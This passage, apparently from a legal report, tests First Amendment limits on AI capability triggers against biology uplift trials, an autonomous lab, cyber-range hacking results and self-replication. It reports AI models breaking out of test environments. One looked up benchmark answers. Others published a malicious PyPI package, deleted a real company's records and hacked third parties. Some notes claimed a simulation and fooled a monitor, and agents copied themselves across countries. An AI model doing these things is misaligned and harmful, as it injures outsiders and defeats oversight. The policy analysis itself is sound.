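If the Court declines the case, it will not have endorsed Krause's reasoning, and her factors will bind federal judges only in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Many of the largest AI developers are in California, in the Ninth Circuit. That court withdrew its encryption ruling in *Bernstein*, so a judge there could follow Krause, follow *Junger* or work out another test.

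## Biological weapons instructions and automated laboratories

Laboratory biology usually requires more of a person than printing a gun, where the file can determine the shape of every part. A novice with instructions from a chatbot still has to find materials, work by hand for weeks and notice when something has gone wrong. Instructions for biological weapons are therefore the central example of an informational capability. Their danger is also hard to test because it depends on how well people can use them.

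Robots are starting to change this. Language models can now order experiments that machines carry out, much as a printer carries out a file.

### Scores on expert questions

The cheapest way to test a model is to ask it questions. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment fails. This knowledge is dual-use, meaning it could serve medicine or weapons, but the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61%, against 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio tested a version with the biology filters switched off and left out any question the model refused. The score therefore reflects the model's knowledge, and an ordinary user would get less help.

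A regulator could make such a score the trigger, but the threshold would be hard to choose. On a similar test about human pathogens, all 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* beat the experts' 31%, and the top five were within one percentage point of each other. A trigger set at expert level would have applied to all of them, and a much higher one might have separated models by differences too small to matter. A score-based trigger would also be the easiest kind to attack as content-based, because the examiner grades a model's answers on a chosen subject.

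### A trial with 153 novices

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use that help to do laboratory work, so the research group Active Site ran a trial to find out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial.

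The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modeled on producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no written procedures, and had to pick their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

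The study mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. More people in the model group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

This result is easy to overread because so few participants in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. With the lower numbers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter and with models multiplying it by 2.6. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical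 task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

One explanation for the weak result is that biology takes tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) attribute part of the failure to bad advice from the models. They reread the participants' chats and notebooks for one task, in which people had to choose the right materials before starting work by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the obstacle was poor manual skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method,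 and 12 out of 29 is a respectable rate for beginners. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

### Larger effects on a computer

Models help novices much more when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with and without models eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, lists the sample as 57 novices. The study shows a clear effect on answering questions, but it did not test whether participants could make anything.

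Developers publish their own tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The same comparison lists a controlled trial of two Anthropic models from 2025, in which people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. It reports these ratios without a statistical test.

Anthropic's more recent exercises use experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Anthropic's newest model with looser safeguards. Each participant worked on one of two research scenarios, and 27 of the 32 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the submitted work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for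 feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

Those figures come from participants' opinions and graders' estimates, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second, more serious threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what number would have crossed it. A company can leave a threshold in its own policy that unclear, but a statute that imposed penalties on the same basis would be open to challenge as too vague.

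### The listener inside the measurement

*BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing whether models refuse dangerous requests, describes uplift studies as measuring whether AI assistance changes human performance. Such studies therefore need human participants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier pair of models applies the same idea to the company's thresholds, which describe what someone could do after talking to the model. The first threshold concerns help to people with a basic technical background, and the second concerns a model that could stand in for rare experts.

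A trigger based on uplift therefore measures how communication affects its audience, and courts treat that as a sign that a law regulates content. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), a Georgia county charged more for a parade permit if it expected to spend more on policing a hostile crowd. The Supreme Court held that listeners' reaction to speech is not a content-neutral basis for regulation.

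Measuring uplift objectively does not make the law content-neutral. A government could argue that an uplift trial does not involve examining what the model wrote. In Active Site's trial, instruments counted living cells, and the scoring staff did not need to read any chats. But whether the cells survived depended partly on what participants had learned, and a regulator would choose the tasks because they resemble weapons work.

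The government could also point out that gaining a dangerous skill is more serious than taking offense at a parade. A court should weigh that difference when it decides whether the law is justified, but the difference has little bearing on the earlier question of which test applies.

### Who bears the uncertainty

If strict scrutiny applies, the government has to prove that the problem is real. California failed to do so in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), where it relied on psychological studies to defend a ban on selling violent video games to children. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court that because the state bore the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof will not suffice." He found that the studies showed at most a correlation between the games and small effects on children's behavior, and that one of the state's own experts had found similar effects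 from cartoons, which California did not restrict.

Uplift trials avoid the first of those faults because they assign access to a model at random, so a large difference between the groups can be attributed to the model. Comparing the model with the internet also deals with the cartoon problem, because it measures only what the model adds to a search engine. A clear positive result on physical tasks would be about the best evidence a legislature could offer. But it would also confirm that the danger comes from informing people, so the government could hardly use the same trial to argue that its law has nothing to do with speech.

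The large effect that Zhang and colleagues found is less useful in court than it looks. It shows that models inform beginners very well, which few people doubt, but not how many of those beginners could then do harm. Only forecasts currently address that question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift. A court might accept such a forecast as support for evidence from a trial like Active Site's, but probably not as a substitute for it.

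A developer would cite the null result, 5.2% against 6.6%, and the government would correctly reply that a trial this small cannot rule out a substantial effect. But under *Brown* the government needs evidence that the effect exists, and a trial that found no effect does not provide it. The government's case is further weakened because more than half of the internet group grew cells without any model. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that lab inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest path to misuse requires only basic skills. If that is right, the world is more dangerous than many people assume, but some of that danger exists without AI, and a law aimed at AI models would not remove it.

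The government has two better replies. First, Hong and colleagues caution against using their findings to estimate the worst that the newest models could do, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. Second, the Supreme Court's deference to Congress in *Humanitarian Law Project* would help, at least if the law were federal. Even so, the published laboratory evidence would probably not be enough to defend a ban on release. It would much better support a duty to run further tests, since uncertainty is a reason to test.

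A legislature could also make the trigger depend on evidence about each model, so that a null result would exempt that model without invalidating the statute. But there is little time to gather this evidence before release. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. Participants in Active Site's trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and the results came out about six months later. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that such trials do not fit commercial release schedules and suggests running them every six months to check whether the quicker tests are meaningful. A regulator who has to decide before release would thus have to rely on question sets, which are further removed from any harm.

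Most of the controlled evidence also concerns novices, who may not be the most dangerous users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. GovAI wants researchers to begin piloting trials with experts. Without such trials, a court can infer little about trained people from a null result for novices.

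### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, machines did much of the work that a person reading instructions would otherwise do. OpenAI describes Ginkgo's cloud laboratory as an automated lab that customers run remotely through software, while robots do the experiments and return the data. The two companies connected the lab to GPT-5 and gave the model the harmless goal of making a standard glowing test protein more cheaply.

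In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues explain how a round worked. GPT-5 wrote a batch of recipes as a data file. Software checked that each recipe made scientific sense and that the equipment could carry it out, and other software turned the file into instructions for the machines. Robots mixed the ingredients, let the reactions run and measured the protein. The measurements went back to GPT-5, which analyzed them and designed the next batch. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different recipes, though OpenAI's announcement gives more than 36,000. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published figure of $698.

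The paper says that human intervention was "largely limited to reagent and consumables preparation, loading and unloading." That is a fair description of the physical work within each round, but people did much more between rounds. When GPT-5's notes reported that identical mixtures gave different results, the staff changed several stock solutions so that the machines could measure them more accurately. They also bought some of the ingredients GPT-5 had suggested and repeated some of the best experiments by hand. After the third round, the staff improved two of the main inputs, then gave the model internet access and a copy of the paper that reported the record result. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reported that a unit conversion error spoiled one plate of experiments and that the work still needed human oversight.

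Robots ran experiments from the model's recipes without anyone needing to read them, while scientists read the model's notes, agreed with some of the suggestions and made purchases based on them. In this report's terms, the model showed a functional capability in the recipes and an informational one in the notes, often within the same week.

### One recipe for a reader, a technician and a robot

If GPT-5 sends its best recipe for the glowing protein to a biology student, the student can study it, doubt it, change it or ignore it. The recipe informs a person, like any recipe in a book, so the case for First Amendment coverage is about as strong as it can be for AI output.

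A technician whose employer has told her to carry out whatever the model sends resembles the obedient customers in *Vartuli*, where the trading signals they followed did not count as covered speech. The comparison is inexact because phoning a broker takes no skill, while a technician may notice that an ingredient has clumped or that the quantities look wrong by a factor of a thousand. She has no say in whether to make the protein, but her judgment may well decide whether the experiment works.

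*Vartuli* depended on whether the seller meant the customer to use her own mind and will. A court could focus on the technician's orders and treat the recipe as only a command, or focus on her skill and treat it as advice to a professional. The first reading seems closer to the case, because AVCO's customers also had to know how to place an order. But it would give the government dangerously broad power if courts applied it beyond workplaces like this one. Many of Active Site's novices presumably followed a model's advice because they could not judge it, and nobody had ordered them to obey. If ignorance were enough to turn advice into a command, beginners would lose their claim to receive information when they need it most.

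Most of these doubts disappear when the recipe goes to a robot. The robot doesn't judge the purpose or the method, and the checking software only confirms that the instructions are valid. The judge in *Corley* said something similar about a program that instructs a computer. Even if the recipe contains the same words the student read, regulating the robot leaves the student free to read them.

### A trigger for the robot alone

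A legislature could try to regulate only this last case. Duties would begin when a model connected to an automated laboratory completes a listed procedure without a person choosing the steps. The listed procedures would be harmless but require the same skills as dangerous work. Like the rule on completed network intrusions, this trigger depends on a result, so the government could argue for intermediate scrutiny if the First Amendment applied at all. Scalia distinguished *Brown* from cases under that milder test, in which courts defer more to a legislature's predictions, so weak evidence would hurt the government's case less.

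The phrase "no person chooses the steps" would need a careful definition. A rule that applied only when no person took part would exclude Ginkgo's laboratory, because people loaded the ingredients. A rule that applied only when the model ran a whole project alone would also exclude it, because people improved the inputs between rounds. A rule applied to a single round would cover it. A developer might then add a person to approve every batch, and the regulator would have to find out whether that person ever refuses one.

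Tests of this kind already exist. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes a task in which the model writes code to operate a laboratory robot, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have beaten the median expert on laboratory automation tasks. As with network intrusions, a trigger based on what the robot did would be legally safer than one based on the code the model wrote.

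OpenAI has gone further by testing a model in a simulated laboratory. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes its description of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out work that would take several weeks in a real facility. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human steering once a run had begun. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for concerning results, and a legislature would have to set one with even less information.

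Testing a model on a harmless substitute also cannot show what the model would be used for. The skills that cut the cost of a test protein also make automated laboratories worth building, so a trigger based on general laboratory skill would cover a great deal of useful science. Most of that burden would fall on experiments rather than speech, so the problem is more practical than constitutional. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by imposing duties only when a model has access to a real laboratory, or by requiring the laboratory to check what its customers order.

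### What a robot-only trigger would miss

At present, such a trigger would miss most of the biological risk that developers worry about. Both of Anthropic's thresholds concern help given to people. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in the spring or summer of 2026, it judged that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that wanted to do harm. Such groups can hire scientists to do the laboratory work, so they do not need robots.

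Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. The concern was about the help Claude gave to people who already worked in science. Five cases that one company chose to publish cannot show how common such use is, but a trigger that applies only when a model runs a laboratory would not have been designed for any of them.

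A trigger based on functional capabilities should miss less of the risk as laboratories automate, because a model could then run experiments without a skilled person. The pace of that change is hard to predict. Ginkgo's laboratory still depended on people for supplies and repairs, and Active Site's trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

Developers can cover some of the gap themselves, because the First Amendment restrains governments and not private companies. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, reasoning that skilled wrongdoers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A law that restricted biology answers that broadly would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny. Anthropic could impose the block overnight, but it could lift it just as easily. A state that confined its trigger to robots would be relying on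 every developer of a capable model to adopt a similar block and keep it.

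## Autonomous hacking

Hacking is the clearest example of a functional capability because a break-in happens entirely on computers, where a model can carry out every step. A laboratory robot still needs people to load it. Hacking ability is also easier to measure than help with biology, because the test needs no human participants.

At least one developer already applies a hacking trigger to itself. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits, which are programs that use flaws unknown to the software's maker, in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and execute a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI rated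 GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" when it launched the model in November.

### What a cyber range measures

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers build for a model to attack without hurting anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs several. AISI describes them as networks of machines, services and weaknesses that experts arrange in a chain, so an attacker must get through each stage to reach the next. The testers give the model a starting point and a goal, and it then works alone, often for many hours.

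Testers commonly judge success by whether the model retrieves a "flag", a secret they store on a machine it has to break into. Anthropic explains that these capture-the-flag exercises don't prescribe a method. The model gets credit for retrieving the flag and none for explaining network security, however well it does so.

The flag is usually a string of characters, but it matters only as proof of entry. A developer's argument that the score depends on what the model writes would therefore be weak. But a model can also get an answer without doing the task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A statute should therefore require testers to confirm the break-in with evidence from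 the attacked machines.

A range can also measure partial progress. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a paper on benchmarks of this kind, argues that a good evaluation should show which parts of the work an agent can do, as well as how often it succeeds. A legislature could follow that advice and set a trigger partway through the attack. Whether a model completes a given step is still a fact about a machine, so the trigger would not become a rule about content.

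### The Zero Energy results

In December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, writes that a US security company helped build the range and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for models to find. AISI told the models only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

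AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that neither model failed in any run it completed, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

The conditions favored the models in several ways:

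- AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not describe what the public can get from them.
- The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was responding to the attack.
- A setup error in a router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines.
- Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked recent security fixes.

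Zorz adds that the simulated company, unlike most real organizations, had no real users and no cloud services. The results therefore show that these models can get through a well-designed network on their own when nobody is defending it, but not how often they would defeat a bank with a security team on duty. Of the conditions, the setup error may be the most awkward for a legal trigger, because a developer that faced penalties after a flawed test would have good reason to demand another one, and a statute should give it that right.

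Tests outside a simulation support the same conclusion. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for developers, tests them on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top "Elite" category. The choice of test matters because a trigger based on Zero Energy alone would have treated GPT-5.6 Sol as harmless.

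Legislators would also have to decide whether to require testing with safeguards on or off. A company that runs a model on its own machines can fairly argue for testing with them on, because only the guarded version can hurt people. That argument fails for models with published weights, just as it does for a version released without tools.

According to Zorz, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. In biology, the lack of that measurement would be the main gap in the evidence, but a trigger based on completed break-ins does not need it. Testing without human participants is also fast. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, in the week before its release, so a regulator who must decide before release could realistically have range results in time.

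### Break-ins on the real internet

Some models have broken into real systems while developers were testing them. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises from one outside partner. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models were running without their usual safeguards.

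In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. In a second incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In a third, an internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated organizations and stopped once it identified the organizations as real. In the fourth, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

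The UK institute had a separate incident in its own testing, also with Mythos 5. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These incidents matter for the First Amendment question because the injured parties were not an audience. The company that lost records had not asked Claude anything, read its answer or decided to act on it. Anthropic notes that the models alternated between reasoning and using tools with no human turns in between, so no one on the models' side was exercising judgment either. The PyPI incident is a slightly weaker example because a person may have started some of the fifteen installations. But someone who installs a package without knowing what it contains exercises about as much judgment as the person who clicked on DeCSS, the DVD program in *Corley*.

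The autonomous hacking incidents also give the government evidence of harm to actual victims, which it lacks for biological weapons advice, where it relies on uplift trials and forecasts. Even under intermediate scrutiny, a government must show that the harm it is addressing is real and not conjectural.

Criminal law deals poorly with this kind of harm. The federal hacking law mainly covers people who intentionally access a computer, and it is hard to identify such a person when the developer told its model that the exercise was a simulation. A preventive duty on developers would cover cases that prosecutors could not, which is a good reason for the government not to rely on punishing hackers alone.

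The incidents do not support every kind of duty, however. They were rare, and Anthropic found no other cases as severe when it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to mount a cyberattack, and believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The incidents most directly support a rule requiring developers to isolate the networks on which they test capable models. Such a rule would withhold no information, and a developer would struggle to find a First Amendment objection to it. A ban on release would need further evidence about what the models do when customers use them.

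### One flaw in three forms

The line between telling and doing is hardest to draw when a model finds a new flaw in software. Suppose a model discovers that a hospital's records system lets a stranger log in as a doctor. It could report the flaw to the company that makes the system, write a demonstration program (a "proof of concept") that logs in as a doctor when someone runs it, or log in itself and take the records.

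The written report is ordinary informational output and among the most useful things these models produce. AISI used several models for two weeks to look for mistakes in its own cloud systems, and it found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A criminal could misuse the same report before the owner fixed the flaw, but would have to read it and act on it. A trigger worded to cover models that "can identify and explain software flaws" would face strict scrutiny, like the nerve agent rule, and would also impose duties because a model helps defenders.

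The demonstration program is harder to classify. Software companies often want one because it proves that the flaw is real and lets their engineers reproduce it, so people read the program and learn from it. Under *Corley* and *Junger* it is speech, though a law aimed at what the program does would face only intermediate scrutiny. Under the Third Circuit's five factors, the answer would depend on the circumstances. A short, annotated program that a researcher sends to the hospital's supplier looks expressive, while the same program in a ready-to-run package for buyers who never read the code looks functional.

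A capability trigger applies before anyone knows which of those a user will request. It could still include demonstration programs with fairly little First Amendment risk if testers run each program and record only whether it gains access. OpenAI's threshold includes developing working exploits, and a statute that copied this part would probably survive if "working" meant that the exploit had succeeded in a test. But the government would have to justify a larger burden than it would for a trigger limited to break-ins, because the rule would also cover models that write such programs only for the people who fix the flaws.

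The executed break-in is the only one of the three that the government can confidently name in a trigger. The recipient is the hospital's server, so the government can still use both of its defenses of the network trigger.

Limiting the trigger to break-ins would probably narrow its coverage less than it seems. A model that can get through a network like Zero Energy has to find flaws and build tools on the way, so the trigger would also cover many of the models that are most dangerous as advisers. It would not cover a model that finds serious flaws but cannot exploit them.

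### The Kimi experiment

A developer could reply that the wording of a law's trigger makes no difference if the only way to stop a model from hacking is to remove information about hacking from it. In that case, a duty triggered by action would in practice remove information.

Moonshot has published a rare test of this. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it found that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training text and security tasks among the training exercises. The company planned to publish the weights, which cannot be recalled after release, so it removed both and kept the general programming material. It then compared the resulting model with a version trained without the cuts.

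The benchmark used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model got the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3%.

The model's success rate fell by a modest 9.5 percentage points, though the change is slightly more impressive as a doubling of the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The model is still very capable of hacking, since it takes control of real software in about four out of five tasks, and anyone can now download it.

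The most likely explanation is that hacking draws mainly on general skill at programming and at persisting with long tasks. AISI regards attack capability as increasingly a by-product of gains in these general skills, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Moonshot's launch post on the Kimi website describes much more practice across hundreds of kinds of task, with improvements in every domain. That would explain how K3.1 Pro beat its predecessor by almost 48 points even after the cuts.

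There is some evidence that hacking ability can be separated from general programming ability. Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on exploits. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on answers from Claude, from which Anthropic's filters had already removed advanced hacking material. If so, the missing material weakened the model's hacking, but the next version closed most of the gap within a few months. This evidence doesn't show that the ability to hack can be separated from the ability to explain hacking. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show this either, because it covers only exploit tasks and doesn't test whether the released model also explains security less well.

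#### If a developer can comply only by removing text

Suppose that a statute imposed duties on the developer of any open-weight model that solved more than 85% of such tasks. It would have covered the uncut version of Kimi but not the released one, so Moonshot could have avoided the duties by removing the material. The statute might therefore leave users with less information, even though its text never mentioned information.

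The Supreme Court has accepted such side effects on speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York authorities wanted to close an adult bookstore because people were using it for prostitution. The Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent the closure, even though it would end book sales there, because the authorities were responding to the prostitution and not to the books. A government could similarly describe a hacking trigger as a response to hacking rather than to speech.

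The developer's best answer is that the law in *Arcara* applied to all kinds of premises. The Court distinguished it from laws that single out people engaged in expression, such as a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper. A statute that applies only to AI models is more vulnerable to that objection than a general nuisance law. The government would have to persuade the court that the statute singles out the ability to break into computers, and that language models happen to be the products that have it.

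The objection also overlooks that a company running a model on its own machines can comply without removing text. Anthropic tested its controls against the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch this behavior reliably. A company can also limit which tools a model has, or who may use it for security work. Some of these controls also withhold answers, since filters on hacking requests block questions as well as actions, but the company chooses the controls and can narrow them.

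A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the model on release, so training is the main stage at which it can limit what the model does. Even during training, part of what Moonshot removed was practice exercises, which no user would have read. Its figures do not show how much of the fall came from removing the exercises and how much from removing the text.

Hacking ability fell only modestly when the hacking literature was removed from the training data. The government can use this finding to rebut the charge that a hacking trigger is a disguised rule about that literature. But the finding would badly damage any statute that ordered developers to remove security texts from their training data, because the order would select material by subject and the government would have to admit that the model can still hack afterward. A legislature should therefore specify the result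 and leave the method to the developer.

So the law can treat the two capabilities separately even if a developer cannot build a model that has only one of them. A locksmith can use the same knowledge to teach a class or commit a burglary, and the law punishes only the burglary. But because the two capabilities share a skill, developers might be able to get below a threshold only by making their models worse at programming in general. That would burden a great deal of lawful use, and a court applying intermediate scrutiny would have to take that burden into account.

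### The objection that every action is text

A more basic objection is that a language model only generates text. When an agent deletes a company's records, the model writes a line of text, and ordinary software around the model passes it to a server, which carries it out. On this view, a trigger based on break-ins regulates text like any other text, and "functional capability" is only a label, as "treatment" was for Colorado in *Chiles*.

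An AI model that hacks does so by producing text, but so does a human intruder, and nobody thinks that laws against hacking are therefore laws about speech. The important facts are who or what receives the text and what happens as a result. A model that shows a student the command for deleting a database teaches the student something, while a model that sends the command to a live server deletes the records. The characters are identical in both cases, but that is irrelevant to a law against the deletion. The court in *Corley* took the same view of a program's functional capability, and most of the Third Circuit's five factors also favor the government here.

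The comparison with *Chiles* also fails here. Colorado could not describe the harm it feared without referring to what a client heard and understood, but the harm from a deleted database involves no listener. A court can check the label by asking whether the injury would be the same if nobody understood a word. If so, the government is probably regulating an action.

An agent produces some text that people read, including notes in which it reasons about its next step. A trigger should ignore these notes, both for constitutional reasons and because they can be wrong. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was compromising real systems. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident because it relied on the notes and treated the environment as fake. Evidence from the affected systems was more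 accurate than the model's notes.

The reply is weakest when an agent gets in by deceiving a person. It might, for example, pose as the IT department and ask a hospital employee for a password. This attack works only if the employee reads the message and believes it. The government still has a good argument, because fraud has never had much First Amendment protection and the message is part of the crime. But Zero Energy had no real users to deceive, so its results don't measure this skill. The wording of a trigger would also matter a great deal. A rule for models that "can persuade people to reveal passwords" would measure the effect of words on a listener, as an uplift trial does, while a rule for models that gain unauthorized access by any means would cover the same attack without including persuasion in the definition.

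## Self-replication

Self-replication is a model's ability to obtain computing resources, copy its own weights onto them and start the copy running without a person directing the steps. A developer can usually stop a hacking model by shutting it down, but this no longer works once a copy is running on a machine the developer doesn't control. Under a literal reading of the Court's opinion in *Sorrell*, copying weights is speech because weights are information. This complicates a trigger based on self-replication, which otherwise seems the most clearly functional trigger, since one machine sends a file to another and nobody has to read anything.

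### What counts as a replica

For self-replication, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report, requires a complete, working replica, including the weights, the application code and the software environment. The weights do nothing on their own, and an agent also needs a harness, the ordinary software that passes its commands to tools.

Copying a model onto a new machine is not self-replication if a person does it. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, describes installing a small Google model on a cheap household computer, where it switched on a garage light that did not exist. The model misbehaved, but it did not replicate itself, because Saxton installed it.

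Some definitions are much broader. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering every replication as it happens, and it counts starting a helper agent with a different job as replication. Many ordinary products do this, so a statute with this definition would apply to much harmless software. Registration also depends on cooperation, and a model that has escaped its developer's control is unlikely to register its copies.

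Even a true copy may be harmless. In one scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an agent has to keep a service running as demand changes, and starting another copy may be what the operator wants. A drafter could therefore count only copies on machines that the operator has not authorized the model to use.

### From separate tests to a complete chain

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, starting a copy on new machines, and keeping it running. In an early test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, with a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. But RepliBench tests each ability separately and does not test whether a model can perform all the steps in sequence.

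The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at replicating and persisting. All the tests took place in controlled, simplified settings.

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that AI agents had broken into vulnerable machines and set up working copies there when instructed to. In earlier research, models had copied themselves only after researchers gave them access to the target. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, not counting runs in which it refused. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave the same model one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied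 itself to the United States, and successive copies then spread to Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened before the researchers stopped it.

Air and colleagues also tested closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. These models had no access to their own weights, so they tried to install a Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36, again excluding refusals. Neither model replicated itself, but both can set up an AI model on a machine they have broken into, which is most of the skill that self-replication takes.

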